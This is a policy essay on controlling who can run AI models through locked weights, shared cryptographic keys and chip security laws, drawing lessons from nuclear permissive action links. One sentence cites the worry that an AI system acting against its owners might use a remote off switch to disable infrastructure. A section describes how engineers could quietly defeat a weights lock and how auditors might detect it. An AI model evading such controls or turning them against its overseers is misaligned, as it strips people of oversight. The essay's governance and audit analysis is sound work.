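Whoever holds the key to a locked model decides who can run it. The holder could be the company that trained the model, the chipmaker, a government, or several bodies that have to agree. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses making risky AI workloads depend on the approval of several parties, and cites PALs as a precedent.

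### PALs as a precedent for shared control

The proposal puts the control on the chips, not on the weights. Before starting a large training run or a large job that uses a finished model, an operator would describe it to parties such as a government regulator, an independent auditor or an international body. Each party that approved would sign the description with a private cryptographic key, and the chips would start only if every signature was valid. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios may justify it.

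They write that PALs "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a nuclear weapon. Some American units divided a code between two custodians, but a PAL unlocks the weapon for anyone who enters the right code. The rule that two people must be present is a separate control that also covers weapons without a PAL.

The two custodians also served the same government, and they had to follow a genuine order whether or not they thought it wise. In the AI proposal, each party would judge the workload for itself, and the parties might have opposing interests.

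Governments have sometimes shared authority over nuclear weapons, as they did with the Jupiter missiles and in the Minsk agreement of 1991. Neither arrangement depended on a PAL or reliably enforced joint control. An allied crew could have seized the American officer's key to the Jupiters, and under the Minsk agreement Moscow could send its codes alone.

PALs are a much better precedent for separating custody from authority than for joint control. The United States left bombs beside people it did not fully trust but reserved for itself the decision to use the bombs. A developer that installs a locked model on a customer's machines wants the same arrangement. The history of PALs offers little evidence that joint control of a model by two rival states would work.

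Signatures do have an advantage over a PAL code, because each one approves a particular workload, whereas a PAL code unlocks a bomb whatever its target. But the parties can judge only what the operator tells them, and the operator may want to protect trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, an operator might prove that a training run would stay below an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the model's design.

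Sastry and colleagues also recognize that the scheme could concentrate power as well as disperse it. Although no party could start a risky job alone, any party could veto one. Even when everyone agrees, one unreachable party can stop the job, as in the earlier calculation with five code holders.

### Four possible key holders

The same choice arises for a key that decrypts model weights. The last row of the table is for a threshold key, which any three of five holders acting together can release.

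| Key holder | Who could misuse the key | Who could block legitimate use | If the holder is unreachable | If someone coerces the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its managers, or staff who control the key service | The developer, for any of its customers | Its customers cannot restart their models | The coercer can cut off customers or obtain the model |
| Chip maker | The maker or its staff, for every model whose key it holds | The maker, for many developers' customers at once | Models from many developers cannot restart | One order or theft affects many models |
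| Government | Officials, including for political or intelligence purposes | The government, for whole countries | Nobody can restart a model unless officials have delegated authority | Foreign pressure is less likely to work, but a powerful company may influence the agency |
| Any three of five | Three holders acting together | Three holders acting together | The other holders can manage without one or two | Coercing one or two is not enough to obtain the key |

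If any m of n holders can release a key, then m of them can misuse it and n − m + 1 can block its release. If the rule is three of five, both numbers are three. If all five must agree, misuse takes all five, but any one of them can block release.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the usual way to divide a key among several holders. If any two holders should be able to release the key, it is set as the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to determine the line and find the key, but a single point leaves every possible key equally likely. If more holders are required, the line is replaced by a curve that takes more points to determine.

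In the products now on sale, the developer sets the policy for releasing the key. It has good commercial reasons to prevent copying and to keep the model running for paying customers. But the lock doesn't restrain the developer, which normally has a readable copy of the weights. Customers also depend on the developer staying in business, because a bankrupt company may stop running its key service.

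The chip maker has some power no matter who holds the key, because an insider might be able to use the signing secrets in its chips to vouch for a machine that should have failed attestation. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip licensing system that the chip maker would administer, while a regulator would renew the licences.

NVIDIA already influences who gets computing power. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in the summer of 2026 the company's sales staff told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. The instruction was verbal and applied to future contracts. A company that also held keys could apply such a rule to customers who had already bought their machines, and those customers would find it hard to appeal against a rule that was never written down.

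Giving a government the key would come closest to the nuclear arrangement, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous capability. But a president expects never to release a nuclear code, while a government would routinely release a model's key for hospitals, banks and software firms, involving it in ordinary business every day. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture the regulator and that governments have used centralized power to suppress dissent.

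A threshold key looks safest in the table, but that depends on its holders being independent. Suppose the holders are the developer, the chip maker, an American agency, an American auditor and a foreign regulator. If Washington can give orders to all four American holders, it controls the key under either a three-of-five or a four-of-five rule. Always requiring the foreign regulator to take part would prevent this, but would also give that regulator a veto.

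### June 2026: controlling a model without a key

The US government could control access to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026 without a key. In April, the company released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected companies and agencies so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how access changed over the next few months, including access to the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

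| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation |
| 12 June | An export control directive bars non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of US companies |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspends access for all users |
| 26 June | Anthropic says the government will let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies |
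| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available to the public worldwide, and Anthropic is working with the government to offer Mythos to more users, including foreign partners |

The directive restricted access to a service, so users had no locked copy of the weights to decrypt. The government controlled the service by giving the developer an order, and it could have given the same order to a developer that held the key to locked copies.

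A weights lock could not have enforced this directive. Remote attestation identifies a machine and its software, but the directive concerned the user's nationality, and a foreign engineer at an American company may be using an approved machine. Anthropic presumably shut everyone out because it could not quickly separate American users from the rest.

The interruption would probably have affected a customer with a locked copy less, because blocking new key releases for those 18 days would not by itself have stopped a model that was already running.

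The government also pressed developers to restrict its own use of their models less. According to Chatham House, a directive of 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. A developer that held the keys might have to refuse foreign customers at the government's request while placing fewer restrictions on the government than the developer wanted.

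### How a model lock could stay open

Strategic Air Command left its Minuteman lock open because it would have been held responsible for a failed launch. The secretary of defense wanted the lock but did not have to operate it. An AI company could easily be divided in the same way, with a security team that wants the lock and engineers who are blamed when a customer's model won't start.

The engineers could defeat the lock without removing it. They could write a release policy that approves almost any software, leave a machine running for months so that it never has to pass the check again, or keep a readable copy of the weights for testing. Each would look like a sensible convenience to them, and the company could still truthfully say that it had installed the lock.

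An outsider therefore needs more than proof that the equipment exists. Attestation reports sent directly to an auditor would show what software a particular machine was running at a given time. The auditor would also need to see the release policy, because it might approve everything.

The most informative test would be for the auditor to request the key without warning the operator, using a machine that should be refused, perhaps one with altered software or an unapproved chip. A log of refusals and manual overrides would cover the periods between tests. If the log showed no refusals during a year of frequent software updates, the auditor should be suspicious, because a strict key service would have caught some of the mistakes that even honest engineers make.

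None of these tests can rule out a readable copy elsewhere. The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by tracing the weights from the end of training, when the first readable copy usually exists, and checking who has had access to that copy.

Rival governments might accept some of this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, verifying an AI treaty through hardware would pose no worse problems than arms control has already managed. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States agreed to share those of its nuclear weapon bases. The paper also finds that the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones, which is a good reason to begin with modest checks. But it is easier to reveal where a base is than how a lock works, and the 1971 agreement on accidental war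 included no inspections of locks.

### Keys for emergencies

A hospital that depends on a locked model will want a way to restart it when the key service is down. A company that uses a model to defend its network will want one too, since an attacker may start by cutting its connection. The obvious answer is to give these customers an emergency key in advance, which recreates predelegation.

An emergency key also recreates the problem of deciding whether there is an emergency. A dishonest customer could unplug his own network cable and claim that he could not reach the key holder. If the emergency key then decrypted the weights on any machine, anyone willing to fake an outage could bypass the lock.

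The developer can limit the damage in ways that nuclear codes did not allow. It could make the emergency key work only inside the approved machine and only for a fixed amount of computation, rather than a fixed time, because the customer might set back the clock. It could also limit emergency access to an older, less dangerous model, which would be enough for many hospitals, though perhaps not for someone fighting off an attack by a newer model. These limits still depend on the barrier around the processor, because a customer who extracted the readable weights during an emergency would keep them after it ended.

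### The chip-security bills

The Chip Security Act, the main proposal in Congress for securing AI hardware abroad, would not lock model weights, and its recent versions would not lock chips either. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May of that year. A House version cleared committee on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a substantially different text for the annual defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

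| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement for exported chips | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Audits and company attestations | Not mentioned | Count as security mechanisms, under certain conditions |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and may later require them | Does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would confine a chip to an approved area |
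| Waiver | None | Available in limited circumstances, including an undue burden on US competitiveness |

The 2026 text would improve custody. It might help the government learn that a chip had gone missing, but it would not stop the new owner from using the chip. It is therefore closer to the extra guards the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy requested than to a PAL.

Cotton's bill also offers much the same bargain that PALs offered commanders. According to the bill, security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. More chips can go abroad with less diversion if the mechanisms work well, but the government may approve shipments because of a safeguard that turns out to work badly.

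Defeating these controls can be lucrative. TechRadar reports that a rack of NVIDIA's B300 processors sells for about $600,000 internationally, while one reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A foreign cloud company could therefore gain about $2.2 million by diverting a single rack, and the same company might be responsible for running the tracking software.

On 30 November 2026, after a scandal renewed scrutiny of whether its best chips were reaching China, NVIDIA said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* explains that customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, and NVIDIA says it will also keep inspecting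 customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it.

By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to keep the act in the final package, which Congress had not yet passed. She described a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring.

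The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a larger role in decisions about exporting advanced chips. The Commerce Department can now allow or block these exports without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The argument resembles the one over the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, except that an export decision can usually wait for a vote.

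In November the Commerce Department extended the government's controls on services with a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says the rule will take effect after 90 days. Like the June directive on Anthropic's models, the rule relies on the company that runs the machines to turn customers away.

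### Kill switches and foreign buyers

The chip makers' case is strongest against built-in controls that can disable the whole chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a remote kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit in processors that also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

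NVIDIA also cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 that let the government read protected messages by keeping copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument against mandatory location checks, which it says could weaken both American and allied systems.

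Proponents concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues write that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, might use a remote off switch to disable computing infrastructure. They would limit such controls, if anyone builds them at all, to cases where rapid enforcement is especially valuable.

A weights lock is less exposed to the objection. If it fails, one model stops while everything else on the chip keeps running, and the customer knows about the lock when accepting the model. A shared key service would still be a single point of failure. The industry's other complaint, that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible, is harder to maintain now that NVIDIA requires some customers to do it. That requirement does not reverse the company's position on kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence reports on a chip without disabling it.

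Foreign buyers have a different worry, that the seller has hidden a back door in the product. After the United States let NVIDIA resume sales of its H20 processors to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chips contained one, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. NVIDIA denied it. Pakistan had the same suspicion about American locks for its warheads. In June 2026, the European Union lost access to Mythos within days of being offered it, without any hidden switch, which gives buyers a more immediate reason for concern.

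Cotton's bill contains the proponents' main reply, that the United States can supply more technology to its partners if the technology is secure. A buyer with no comparable model of its own may well prefer a locked one to none. But some countries already prefer Chinese models with public weights, as Chatham House notes, and nobody can cut them off from a copy they have downloaded.

A threshold key, which requires m shares to run the model, cannot fully resolve the dispute. The United States can block the model only if all the other holders together have fewer than m shares, but a foreign government that buys the model is safe from an American cut-off only if those same holders have at least m. No division of the shares meets both conditions, so either the United States gives up its ability to block the model or the buyer accepts that it could be cut off.

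### Concentrated power and the spread of capabilities

Advocates of open models object that a few key holders would decide who may use the most capable systems. Sastry and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite two critics of strict AI controls, Jeremy Howard and Adam Thierer. They accept that control over computing is now fairly widely distributed and that centralizing it could entrench existing inequalities.

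They propose that governments leave small-scale computing alone, use advance controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has occurred, periodically review which technology to control, and build in procedural safeguards. These limits are sensible, but the key holders would have to keep respecting them after acquiring the power. The American rules for Mythos 5 changed three times in under three weeks.

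Whether a lock concentrates power also depends on what it replaces. If the developer would otherwise publish the weights, a lock takes control away from everyone who could have downloaded them. If the developer would otherwise keep the model on its own servers, a locked copy gives customers somewhat more control, because they can keep their data on their own machines and may be able to keep working through a short interruption. Open-model advocates have the most to fear from a law requiring locks, but none of the chip-security texts would require them.

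Chatham House is more sceptical, arguing that tighter restrictions on models and chips will not fully prevent their spread. One reason, according to Sastry and colleagues, is that each year better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. But they argue that the most capable models will probably still come from a small number of developers as long as more computing power brings better results.

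Hendrycks and colleagues defend restriction by comparing it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rival powers cooperated to keep fissile material from terrorists, and they could share a similar interest in securing chips and model weights. Their argument allows for a lock that eventually fails, as long as the dangerous capability reaches the people preparing to defend against it before it reaches terrorists.

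Anthropic tried to use such a delay in April, when it released Mythos only to selected organizations. They could look for weaknesses in their software and repair them before attackers had a comparable model. The June directive then shut out foreign cyber defenders, who needed that time for the same work.
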